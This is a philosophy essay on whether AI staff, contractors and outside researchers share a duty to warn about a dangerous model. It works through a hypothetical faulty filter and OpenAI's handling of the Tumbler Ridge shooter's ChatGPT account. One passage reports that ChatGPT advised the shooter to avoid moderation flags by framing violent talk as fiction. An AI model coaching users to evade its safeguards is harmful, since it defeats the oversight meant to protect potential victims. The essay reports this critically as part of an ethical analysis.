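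The six employees could easily meet these conditions. Suppose they have used their chat for months to agree on who does what, and generally stick to what they agree. The chat then has a life of its own, in the sense that it could produce a decision to wait for more tests even though each of the six would privately rather go to the board. (Collins describes friends who end up eating pizza that none of them wanted, because each was trying to please the others.)

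If the employees are a collective, their group may have a duty before any of them has posted about the fault. Collins gives the example of three friends out riding who have been choosing their routes by talking. If the friends are a collective, Collins says, the group has a duty to help as soon as one of them falls off her horse, even if nobody has proposed anything. Collins is speaking of objective duties, which people can break without knowing it and without being to blame.

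The purpose of the chat might not matter. If the six had only ever used it to agree on where to have lunch, they would still have had a way of deciding things, just as the riders had a way of choosing routes. But a lunch habit is a slight basis for a duty to warn. By Rovane's test, which Collins uses in her later paper, a group that used its chat only to plan lunch would probably not be an agent.

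The four contractors belong to a collective, the testing firm, but that doesn't make the four of them a collective. If they test separately and report to a manager, they have no way to make decisions as a group of four. They may still be a coalition, depending on whether they share a goal. In *The Tripartite Model*, two tennis players who each want to win don't share a goal, because one wants Stephanie to win and the other wants Holly to win. Likewise, the contractors don't share a goal if each wants to keep their own name out of any scandal. They would share one if they all openly wanted the water plants to be safe.

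The researchers don't know whether anyone else has seen the danger, so the twelve as a whole are probably a combination at first. They don't need to learn one another's names to become a coalition, but each must at least know that she isn't the only one who has seen the danger.

### How the members should think, and what they owe

How members should reason depends on the kind of group they are in. In a collective, they should work through the procedure, so an employee should tell the chat what she has seen and argue for taking it to the board. In a coalition with a moral goal, each member should assume that the others will do their parts in the best plan for reaching it, and then do her own. Collins calls this coalition-reasoning. A tester who reasons this way sends the regulator her recording on the assumption that the contractor will send the logs. A member of a combination can't assume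 this and has to reason from what she actually expects others to do, though she may well conclude that she should try to recruit them.

Colleagues often share a goal that has nothing to do with morality, such as getting a product out on time. Collins says each should then assume the others will keep pursuing that goal, and do the best she can for the people in danger on that assumption. In her response to critics, she accepts that if everyone reasons this way, they may all want to help while each believes the others don't. The six employees could spend a week trying to work around colleagues who agreed with them but hadn't said so.

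Collins holds that members of coalitions and combinations have individual coordination duties instead of a joint duty. Each must respond to the others with the aim of producing the outcome. The *Precis of Group Duties* describes two sorts. Sometimes people should respond directly to one another, as when a tester sees that a contractor has sent her logs and adds the recording. At other times they have a collectivisation duty, which is a duty to take steps towards forming a collective that can then produce the outcome. Frank Hindriks has proposed a similar "duty to join forces" for individuals who lack control over a harm.

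The twelve would not always need to form a group. If each can send her evidence to the same regulator, a committee would waste time. But if they have to agree on who will break a confidentiality agreement, and on what the others will do for her if the firm sues, they need a way of deciding. Even then, as Schwenkenbecher reports the view, they have a duty to form a group only if no other group will do the job better, and the company's own safety board might.

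Coordination duties also require each member to do what she can, without undue sacrifice, to make it reasonable for the others to believe that she will do her part if they do theirs. Björnsson finds this implausible where the others are never going to help. Collins concedes that any sacrifice may then be too much, but she thinks a signal of willingness that requires none is still worth sending, because the others will then know that the failure is theirs alone. A contractor who messages a colleague does take a risk, because the colleague might report the message.

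If the twelve do form a collective, it has the duty to warn, and its members have duties to use their roles in it to get the warning out. A contractor who leaves the group on day six loses the duties that came with membership. Wringe objects that a duty people can escape by refusing it isn't much of a duty. Collins thinks the objection is fair but points out that the contractor may still have ordinary duties to rejoin, to put pressure on the group from outside, or to act by herself.

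### Can a few words change what people owe?

Schwenkenbecher was riding with Jane and Alice when Jane, her friend, fell. She told Alice to take care of the horses while she saw to Jane. On her reading of Collins, that instruction was enough to make her and Alice a collective with a duty to help. If they had done exactly the same things after only exchanging glances, they would have been a coalition, and nobody would have had the duty to help Jane. Schwenkenbecher finds this hard to believe, because Jane's injuries and the two people able to help her would have been the same in both cases. She suggests looking at what people know and can reasonably expect of one another before asking what kind of group they are in.

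Collins replies that people form a collective by committing to a procedure, having a say in it and acting for the group when they carry out its decisions, not by talking. A secret ballot needs hardly any communication, while people in a coalition may talk at length. So six employees might still be only a coalition after posting hundreds of screenshots, but might be a collective if they settle everything with thumbs-up reactions.

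This answers the complaint about words, but not the worry behind it. People can also commit themselves to a procedure in a moment, and it is still odd that this should settle whether anyone had the duty to help Jane. Once the six have agreed to go to the board together, an employee who backs out does let the other five down. But that seems to be a new duty to her colleagues, and it is hard to see why the duty to protect the public should begin only once they have agreed.

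### Reasoning as a team

Olle Blomberg and Björn Petersson use a case about a burning building to try to show how people can have a duty together before any group agent exists. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. Two neighbours, Alessandro and Olivier, arrive from opposite sides, and each has time to reach only one room. They can rescue anyone only if both go to the same room. Both know all this.

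Obviously they should both go to the room with two children. But if each asks "what should I do?", the answer depends on which room the other will choose, and the other is in the same position. If they each ask "what should we do?" instead, the answer is to save the two children, and both can see their part in it. Following the economist Michael Bacharach, Blomberg and Petersson call this team reasoning. They think it explains why we can sensibly tell the neighbours "you must save the two children" even though the neighbours are not an agent. In making that demand, we appeal to each person's ability to look at the situation from the group's point of view.

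A tester and a contractor could be in a similar position. Suppose each has half the proof and knows that the other has the rest. They could both write to the regulator, which can halt the release, or both write to the water utilities, which can only take precautions. Neither recipient will act on half the proof. If the two can't talk to each other, team reasoning leads each of them to write to the regulator.

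Coalition-reasoning gives the same answer, since each assumes that the other will follow the best plan. Blomberg doubts that a shared goal alone gives them any reason to assume this. Collins replies that they also both know which plan is best, and that relying on this is no more mysterious than a shift to the group's point of view. Blomberg's position seems stronger. The tester can use her knowledge of the best plan to predict what the contractor will do only if she thinks the contractor will start from what is best for both of them, and that assumption is already close to team reasoning.

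It doesn't follow that the duty belongs to the pair. Collins objects that she could also work out what her dog ought to do, from the dog's point of view, without giving the dog a duty. The comparison is unfair, because the dog takes no part in the reasoning, whereas the tester and the contractor do the reasoning and act on it. But she is right that they still make two separate decisions.

People also can't always take up the group's point of view at will. Bacharach thought that the situation prompts it and nobody chooses it. If so, it seems unreasonable to demand it of people. Blomberg and Petersson compare it to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit, where someone who knows about both can usually learn to switch. They also suggest that the demand itself may lead people to think as a group. They leave open whether the group then really has a duty or whether it is just useful to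 talk as if it did.

They expect a collective duty to seem more fitting where people's surroundings encourage them to think as a group, as in Held's subway car, where the passengers can easily signal to one another. The employees' chat is a bit like the subway car, but the contractors and researchers have nothing like it. Team reasoning therefore supports a joint duty for the six much better than for the twelve.

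### Where the two camps give different instructions

For most of the ten days, staff who followed Collins would do much the same things as staff who followed Schwenkenbecher's list. They would ask around, then organise the others or act alone.

Collins and Schwenkenbecher could disagree about an employee who knows only that her colleagues want to release on time. Collins tells her to assume that they will go ahead with the release, which may mean going to the board by herself. Schwenkenbecher thinks she should assume this only if she has reason to believe that the fault hasn't changed their minds, so the employee should ask them first. Schwenkenbecher's advice is better here, because asking may take five minutes and the others may have been waiting for someone to ask.

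A contractor might also have different duties on Schwenkenbecher's and Collins's accounts. Suppose she knows that the employees have the other half of the proof but has no idea whether they would come forward, and nothing suggests that she and they openly share a goal. On Schwenkenbecher's account, she may have to send her half to the regulator anyway. On Collins's account, she can't presume that the employees will help, so she should perhaps go to the head of her firm instead if that person might act on her logs alone.

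In other cases, the two sides disagree only about who failed to do what. Suppose again that an employee's appeal to the others gets no reply, and the company releases the model on schedule. Neither side thinks she should have done anything else. Schwenkenbecher can say that the employee and the others had a joint duty to warn, which went unmet through no fault of the employee's. Collins would say that each of the others failed to respond to her, but that they and the employee had no joint duty to warn. If the six in the chat were a collective, Collins would add that the group had also failed.

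## The view that each person who knows must speak

Writers on whistleblowing rarely ask whether a group can have a duty, because they usually have a single person in mind. De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, classes whistleblowing as a solo activity and protest as a group activity. On that classification, a tester who reports the fault to a regulator is blowing the whistle, but six employees who hold a stop-work meeting about it are protesting. If it is right to think of whistleblowing this way, we can work out what each of the twelve owes separately, without asking what they owe together.

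Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation through her work and reports it to end a harmful policy. The whistleblower may report it inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority, or to the public through the media. Boot says going to the public raises the most ethical questions, and the best-known theory of whistleblowing deals with this kind of whistleblowing.

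### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for "engineers and other workers in large corporations" who know that a product is unsafe. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it in De George's own words. Workers are permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
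3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the corporation, including the board of directors.

A worker who meets these conditions may go public but doesn't have to. De George thinks that going public becomes an obligation only if two more conditions hold:

4. the worker has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the worker is right and company policy is wrong; and
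5. there is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

Suppose a tester has reported the fault to her manager, the executive who approves releases and the board, and they all plan to go ahead with the release. She may now tell a newspaper, but she is not obliged to if her only evidence is her memory of a test that went wrong.

The third condition is hard to meet in ten days, since the board may not meet before the release. *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page from TU Delft, gives a less demanding version of the list. A whistleblower need only use as many internal procedures as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable, so a tester who has heard nothing from the executive by day seven would not have to wait for a board meeting the following month. The fifth condition is also less demanding, requiring only good grounds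 for thinking that speaking out will probably avert the harm without too great a sacrifice. That is still a lot to ask, but De George's original wording would excuse almost everyone, because people seldom have strong evidence about what publicity will achieve.

### Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks theories like De George's don't fit the facts about whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he worries about "a flood of exceptions" to them. Whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, and sometimes there is no harm of the relevant kind to prevent. They also carry a heavy burden for a duty that supposedly rests on ordinary concern for others.

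Davis tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA. A teaching case from Texas A&M University (2017) records that the engineers decided against launching the shuttle Challenger, and that Larry Mulloy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their decision. The launch went ahead and the crew died. Boisjoly later testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. His testimony could not save the crew, so if the duty to speak is only a duty to prevent harm, it is not obvious that he had a duty to testify. A defender of De George can answer that the testimony might have prevented the next accident.

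Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, summarises his theory as holding that members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if doing so can keep them from being complicit in it. Complicity is wrong even if no harm follows. Suppose an employee helps write the company's letter telling a regulator that the filter passed every test, knowing this is false, and nobody ever tries to sabotage a water plant. De George's conditions may not apply, since the product did no harm, but on Davis's theory the employee still had a duty to speak.

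Someone who only wants to avoid complicity might resign instead of speaking. That could be enough for a person who has contributed little, such as a new employee who has only attended meetings. Avoiding complicity would require her to refuse to continue, but not to warn anyone. But an engineer who resigns on day six leaves her code behind, and the company will release the model with her work in it. Speaking up may then be the only way left to dissociate herself from the release.

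The theory also applies only if there is a wrong to be complicit in. If nobody in charge knows about the fault on day one, the company is making a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but is not yet knowingly putting people at risk. If an employee reports the fault and the executive reads her report but approves the release anyway, it is much clearer that continuing to work on the release means taking part in something wrong. De George's theory does not require such a wrong, because a product can be dangerous even if everyone who made it meant well.

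### Speaking up as part of the job

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola (2018) argue that whistleblowing, understood as one person's dissent, can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think it is a duty when it is part of an organisation's ordinary practices of public accountability.

Jing reports their argument as follows. The roles in an organisation depend on one another, so wrongdoing by one person threatens the whole, and reporting it helps the organisation to correct itself. An internal investigator who exposes corruption is doing her job, not being heroic. The same could be said of an employee whose job is to look for faults in a model.

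Jing objects that this relies on organisations that are already transparent and working well. The account is most useful to employees if the company has a channel for reporting faults and somebody reads the reports. If the executives have already decided to ignore bad news, using the channel won't correct anything, and somebody may have to go outside the company. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* makes a related criticism of a later account by Ceva and Ferretti. It argues that disclosure should be a last resort and not a common practice, and that people in a hierarchy differ in how much power they have to resist wrongdoing, and so in how responsible they are. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) suggest using the two approaches together, so that whistleblowing can be justified either as an extraordinary act of conscience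 or as an ordinary duty of the organisation's members.

Professional codes are another source of individual duties. *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, a page from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says that whistleblowers "embrace the Code requirement to protect the public welfare". A requirement like this applies to the engineer rather than her job, so she keeps it when she changes employer. But it is too general to settle whether she should protect the public by writing to her manager or by calling a journalist. It also binds only people who belong to the profession, and someone can build or test an AI model without being an engineer in this sense.

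A professional society can ask each member who knows of a risk to speak up, even if the law could not. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, argue that a positive moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible but that legislating for one is not feasible.

### The employee, the contractor and the researcher

De George's conditions fit the employees well, since he was writing about people like them, who have managers to tell and channels to exhaust. The three testers have recordings and logs, so they can meet the fourth condition, but the three who build the product may only have heard about the fault in the chat. If so, they are allowed to go public but don't have to.

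Complicity probably gives the builders at least as strong a reason to speak as it gives the testers. The builders' work is in the product, and they may spend the ten days getting it ready. A tester who has written an accurate report and declined to sign off has contributed much less to the release. But on Ceva and Bocchiola's account, the testers have the clearer duty, because reporting faults is their job. So the three theories agree that employees can have a duty to speak, but disagree about whose duty is strongest.

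The contractors' position is more complicated. In TU Delft's version of the list, the first condition is that the whistleblower's own organisation will do serious harm through its product or policy. A contractor works for the testing firm, whose client owns the dangerous model. Read strictly, the condition covers her only if the firm's own product is part of the danger, such as a report that clears the model. She also has to go through both her firm's channels and the client's, and a manager at the firm may not want to upset a client.

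But it would be odd if a contract between two companies made much moral difference. Davis treats Boisjoly as a classic whistleblower, even though he worked for a NASA contractor, Morton Thiokol. On Davis's theory, the contractors' complicity depends on how the company uses their work. If they report that the model is safe and the executive relies on that, they have helped to release a dangerous model. If they report the fault and the company conceals their report, they have contributed little. Once the company announces that an independent firm has tested the model, however, their silence helps to mislead people.

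The contractors have also promised confidentiality, which is a reason not to speak, but not always a decisive one. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Christopher Wylie, formerly of the data firm Cambridge Analytica, risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements by revealing how millions of Facebook profiles had been harvested. Several federal inquiries followed. How much legal risk a contractor has to accept depends on how demanding the duty can be.

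Neither researcher is a whistleblower by Boot's definition, because the wrongdoing is not in their own organisation. They are hardly complicit either, because they did not build the model, nobody is relying on their approval, and the release would go ahead without them. One of them might be slightly complicit if the company were still quoting a glowing review she had published of the preview.

Some philosophers hold that a person can be complicit by staying silent, as when a man knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and doesn't report it. But on their account he is complicit because he already had an obligation to report it. The account therefore can't show that AI staff who know of a risk must speak, since it assumes that they have an obligation to.

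The researchers also have no role in the company that could give them a duty. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, stress the importance of entrusting oversight primarily to an institution's own members. That makes sense where the members know more than outsiders. It also leaves room for outsiders to act when the members fail, but it doesn't give the researchers an official position from which to do so.

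De George's theory is more helpful to the researchers, although he addressed it to corporate workers. Jing traces the duty in his theory to a general principle about not harming people, which applies to researchers as much as to anyone. They may not need to meet his first three conditions, which set out when a worker may go outside the company, because they owe the company no particular loyalty and have promised it nothing. They can publish whenever they like, if they take care not to teach people how to get past the filter. Whether they must publish depends on the last two conditions, and they would struggle to meet the fourth because the company can answer that the release version is different.

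So complicity can give a duty to at most ten of the twelve. That is awkward for Davis if the regulator will act only on proof from all three groups. The employees and contractors could all do what his theory requires, and the regulator would still lack the evidence about how the public uses the preview.

### When no one person's disclosure would work

A danger can be widely known without anyone reporting it. ASME notes that some ethical problems were well known inside companies but went unaddressed because no one blew the whistle. Doubts can also reach many people at once. According to TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision*, the teleconference before the launch involved 34 people at three locations.

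De George's fifth condition makes this worse when one person's evidence is not enough. Suppose again that the regulator needs three pieces of proof, and that a tester, a contractor and a researcher each hold one. None has good reason to believe that her own disclosure would prevent the harm, so none is obliged to make it. The fourth condition may fail too, since no single piece would convince an impartial observer that the release is dangerous. Yet if all three disclosed what they had, both conditions would be met.

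Whether each person must speak depends largely on what she expects the others to do. If the contractor thinks that each of the other two will come forward with probability *p*, independently of each other, then sending her logs will stop the release with probability *p*². If *p* is a half, her chance of success is one in four. TU Delft's wording requires her to think she will probably succeed, so she has to put *p* above about 0.71. The same is true for the tester and the researcher. If all three put *p* below that, all three are excused, and the company releases the model even though the three together had all the proof needed to stop it.

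Now suppose they talk, and each becomes 90 per cent sure of each of the others. The chance of success is now 81 per cent, so the fifth condition is met for all three. Learning about one another has turned their permission to speak into an obligation, even though they have learned nothing new about the model.

De George excuses the contractor before she and the others have talked, because she has no good reason to think that enough of them will join in. But on Schwenkenbecher's account, if there is a joint duty, she still has to do her part, because she has no good reason to think that too few will. When people know little about each other, whether anyone has to speak can depend on how this condition is worded.

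An individualist might relax the condition. A one-in-four chance of protecting a city's water supply seems enough to oblige somebody to send an email, and it is strange to excuse her because the odds are below a half. This is a good reply, and De George's threshold looks too high when the harm is very great, but the problem remains. If each of the three puts *p* at a tenth, the chance of success is only one in a hundred. A contractor might reasonably hesitate to break a promise for that, especially since a lone disclosure can also be mistaken.

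Davis avoids the problem because his theory doesn't require an employee to expect success. Her duty is to stop being part of the wrong, and she can do that even if the regulator ignores her. His is therefore the only one of these theories that comes close to requiring each person to speak whatever the others do. But a duty to stop being part of a wrong is not quite a duty to protect the public, and it might lead the tester to go to a newspaper with a third of the proof when she could have found the rest a day later.

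### A duty to recruit

A better individualist reply is that if the contractor can't stop the release alone but could with help, she has a duty to look for help. De George's list leaves out this step. Workers who follow it go to their superiors but not to their colleagues, so three testers with different managers could each follow it without learning that the other two had done the same.

The fifth condition doesn't excuse people from recruiting as well, because De George imposed it on going public, which can do great damage to the company and to the person who speaks. An attempt to recruit will often fail, but asking a colleague what she has seen usually risks much less, so a small chance of success can be reason enough to ask. If the colleague agrees to join, the contractor also has better evidence about what a disclosure would achieve, and may now meet the conditions for going public.

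For the researchers, who may have to publish something in order to find the others, recruiting and warning can be the same act.

Strictly, the duty to recruit is an individual duty, not a joint one. People who hold a joint duty hold it only together, but the contractor could have a duty to recruit even if everyone else refused to listen, and she would fulfil it by making a serious attempt. Collins's duty to take steps towards forming a group is individual in the same way. The individualist does have to accept joint ability, because the contractor has a reason to look for a tester only because the two of them could do together what neither could do alone. Collins accepts joint ability without accepting joint duties.

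In the harder case, the tester, the contractor and the researcher have recruited one another and agreed to write to the regulator, but each waits for somebody else to write first. As the days pass, each becomes less sure of the other two, until none of them has good reason to think that her letter would do any good. By De George's conditions, nobody is now obliged to write. All three have done their recruiting, yet the regulator has received nothing. Someone who believes in joint duties can say that the three of them together owed the regulator a warning and failed to give it.

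An individualist can say that something went wrong here only by adding more duties. Perhaps each of the three had to reassure the others, or to go first if that was not too dangerous. These duties are sensible, and a person could easily hold any of them alone. But the individualist is now asking the three to look for one another, answer when asked, reassure one another and then send what they have, which is very nearly what a joint duty would have required. The remaining disagreement is about whether the missing warning was one failure shared by all three or several individual failures.

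## The view that the duty belongs to the company

The company doesn't have the problem that the tester, the contractor and the researcher had when each waited for somebody else to write first. It holds the testers' recordings, receives the testing firm's reports, and can measure how long people's conversations with the preview last. As a group agent, it can decide to send all of this to the regulator without anyone having to guess what eleven other people will do. So perhaps the duty to warn was the company's from the start, and the people around it owe only what their roles require.

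### Why the company?

This view avoids the dispute about whether unorganised people can have a duty, since both Collins and Schwenkenbecher accept that an organised body can have one. The company can also act, because it controls the release and can postpone it with a single decision.

A company can usually find out more than any of its staff. A reviewer who reads an alarming conversation sees one user. Her employer can compare that user with thousands of others, look up what came of earlier reports to the police, and ask a psychologist. Similarly, a contractor who finds a fault in a model may not know that an engineer has since fixed it. Companies sometimes have all the information and never put it together, but they at least have managers and meetings for doing so, which the twelve do not.

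Warnings can also hurt people. If the danger comes from a user, telling the police means handing over private conversations, and the user may only have been writing a crime novel. A company can decide how serious a threat must be before it is reported and apply that standard to everyone. If each reviewer followed her own standard, whether a user was reported would depend on who read the messages.

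Victims can also achieve much more by suing a company than by suing a reviewer. A court can make the company produce its records and pay compensation, and the company can then change its rules for every later case.

On this view, staff do their part by accurately reporting what they know to someone with the authority to act. They may argue as hard as they like before the decision, but they must accept it afterwards. The six employees would tell the executive who approves releases, and the contractors would tell the head of their firm. The view barely applies to the two researchers, who have no role in either organisation. They can write to the company, but it isn't clear why they should accept its answer.

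### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI staff discussed whether to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days that month, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The company's automated systems flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

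The Wall Street Journal later revealed the discussion among the staff. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, about a dozen employees took part, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

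In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, then the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### Did the staff decide, or did their managers?

Reports differ on who decided not to alert the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that a dozen staff debated whether to alert the authorities "but ultimately decided not to". According to The Decoder, some of the staff asked for the police to be told and management decided against it. Both articles summarise the same Wall Street Journal report, so they are not independent evidence, and one of them has probably simplified it.

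The people suing OpenAI say that its leaders overruled the staff. As Bond describes their complaints, the company's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the messages "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The complaints from September add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, rejected the recommendation. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, meaning that the plaintiff believes this but may not yet be able to prove it. British Columbia has also sued, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province too claims the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation.

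Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that political and public relations considerations play no part in such decisions. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not deny that somebody recommended telling the police.

Some of the staff therefore probably wanted to warn the police, but nobody has yet shown in court who turned them down or why. The decision was OpenAI's whether reviewers made it under a company rule or an executive made it for them. Who made it, and why, matters more to the staff who disagreed. A dissenter had some reason to doubt her own judgement if colleagues who had read the same messages thought them harmless, but not if an executive overruled her out of worry about publicity.

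### The threshold and the privacy of users

OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold for telling the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The plaintiffs describe the staff as concluding that the threat was credible, but do not mention whether the staff thought it was imminent. The reviewers and the company could have agreed that the threat was credible and disagreed about whether it was imminent.

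In one sense the company was right that the danger was not imminent, since the attack came eight months later. But people who carry out mass shootings may plan for months, and a rule that applies only when danger is imminent will miss them while there is still time to intervene. A reviewer might therefore have objected either to how her managers applied the rule or to the rule itself.

OpenAI's public explanation of its privacy concerns is brief. Bond reports Kwon's statement that the teams look for signs of violence while protecting users' privacy, and that they consult experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The law professor Anat Lior sets out the concerns more fully in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026). Lior points out that AI companies have access to private information from millions of people, including conversations about their relationships, health and legal problems.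 Violent language is common online, so a company that reported it freely would report many people who meant no harm. It might also start watching its users more closely, and governments could collect and misuse what it found.

These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they don't show that it should require imminent danger. They are also weaker if trained reviewers had read the conversation in question and found the threat credible.

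### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

Much of what the public now knows about Van Rootselaar comes from conversations she had after the June decision, so it cannot count against that decision. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2025 she sent ChatGPT a photograph of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and that ChatGPT advised her, on the second account, to avoid further flags by presenting violent talk as fiction. In the months before the attack she also talked daily on Discord, a messaging platform, with a person whom American prosecutors have since charged with conspiracy to commit murder and who has pleaded not guilty.

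The reviewers had several days of messages about gun violence and may also have known of a target. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) repeats an earlier Mother Jones report that OpenAI closed the shooter's first account because she had asked about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall. If that is right, the messages were not wholly abstract fantasies. But Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and a mall is neither a named person nor the school she attacked.

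OpenAI now points out that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That helps show that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, but it is less relevant to whether the police should have heard about her, because they could have looked into a threat against a mall.

The later messages raise a separate question about how hard OpenAI looked for a second account. They were in its own systems, so the company could perhaps have found them even if no employee knew they were there. Altman's apology doesn't settle whether the June decision was wrong, since people can regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it. It is also uncertain whether the police would have prevented the shooting.

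### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. The province, the local school district and others also sued, bringing the total to 41 suits by November, all before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in a federal court in California. The main claim is that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. The province also wants the company to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

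OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, schools, firearms rules and mental-health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied that the most important evidence, including the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

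On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss the suits. They argued that they had no duty to alert the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product that can be legally defective. On 3 December Corley ordered that most of Van Rootselaar's conversations go into the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and set 8 December for filing the full complaints. A hearing on whether the cases should move to Canada was due on 17 December. As of early December, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone.

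The lawsuits support the claim that victims can hold a company accountable. The judge can open records that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed, and those records may show who decided what. But this is happening after eight people have died, so it can't replace a good decision at the time.

A company can also change its rules. Since the shooting, OpenAI has reviewed past cases, tightened its process for assessing threats and set up direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, according to a Canadian minister's office quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The office said it was too early to call these changes sufficient. If a dozen employees had called the police on their own, they might have prevented one attack, but they could not have made these changes.

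### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Some of the legal argument depends on a Californian case about therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued the university.

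In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that if a therapist concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone who can reasonably be identified, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. California put the rule into statute in 1985, and therapists there can now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police. Lior counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that have neither rule.

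Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the Tumbler Ridge victims, has invoked this duty against OpenAI. The company answers that neither it nor Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under Californian law (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). That is true, so the disagreement is over whether judges should extend the rule to companies that hold the same sort of knowledge.

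Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes that companies have a narrow duty to warn. A company may have special knowledge of a threat from someone who uses its service, and its confidentiality obligations are weaker than a therapist's, so it has less reason to stay silent. The duty would begin only after an automated system had flagged a user and human staff had reviewed the case. OpenAI's handling of Van Rootselaar's first account meets both conditions.

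Extending the duty from therapists to AI companies raises several problems. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and the staff who review conversations are not clinicians. Poddar named his victim, but many chatbot users talk about violence without naming anyone. A company might also stop reviewing conversations to avoid learning anything that would give it a duty, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance.

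A separate Californian suit is much closer to Tarasoff than the invented company's faulty filter is. In the suit, a woman says that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and failed to warn the people he had named in his conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Those people would have been easy to identify. The filter case has no patient and no named victim, and the people at risk are whoever would drink the water if somebody misused the model.

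Tarasoff also supports the company view less than it may seem to. The parents sued an institution, but the court described a duty of therapists, who are individuals working in hospitals and clinics. The therapist had already told the police, who had the power to detain Poddar but released him, and the court still recognised a duty to protect Tarasoff herself. The comparison with employees is loose, because the police were not the therapist's managers, but it suggests that a person's duty need not end when she has told the proper authority and it has decided to do nothing.

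### The case for accepting the decision

If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police, did those staff still have a duty to call?

One reason to think an employee shouldn't go outside the company after it decides against a warning is that an organisation can't decide anything if its members follow only the decisions they agree with. On Collins's account, members of an organised group are committed to accepting the results of its procedure. An employee who argues her case, loses and then calls the police anyway is treating the outcome of the discussion as binding on everyone but herself.

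She may also be mistaken. If experienced people have considered her evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, she should become less confident. They may know things she doesn't, such as how often users who write similar messages turn out to be harmless.

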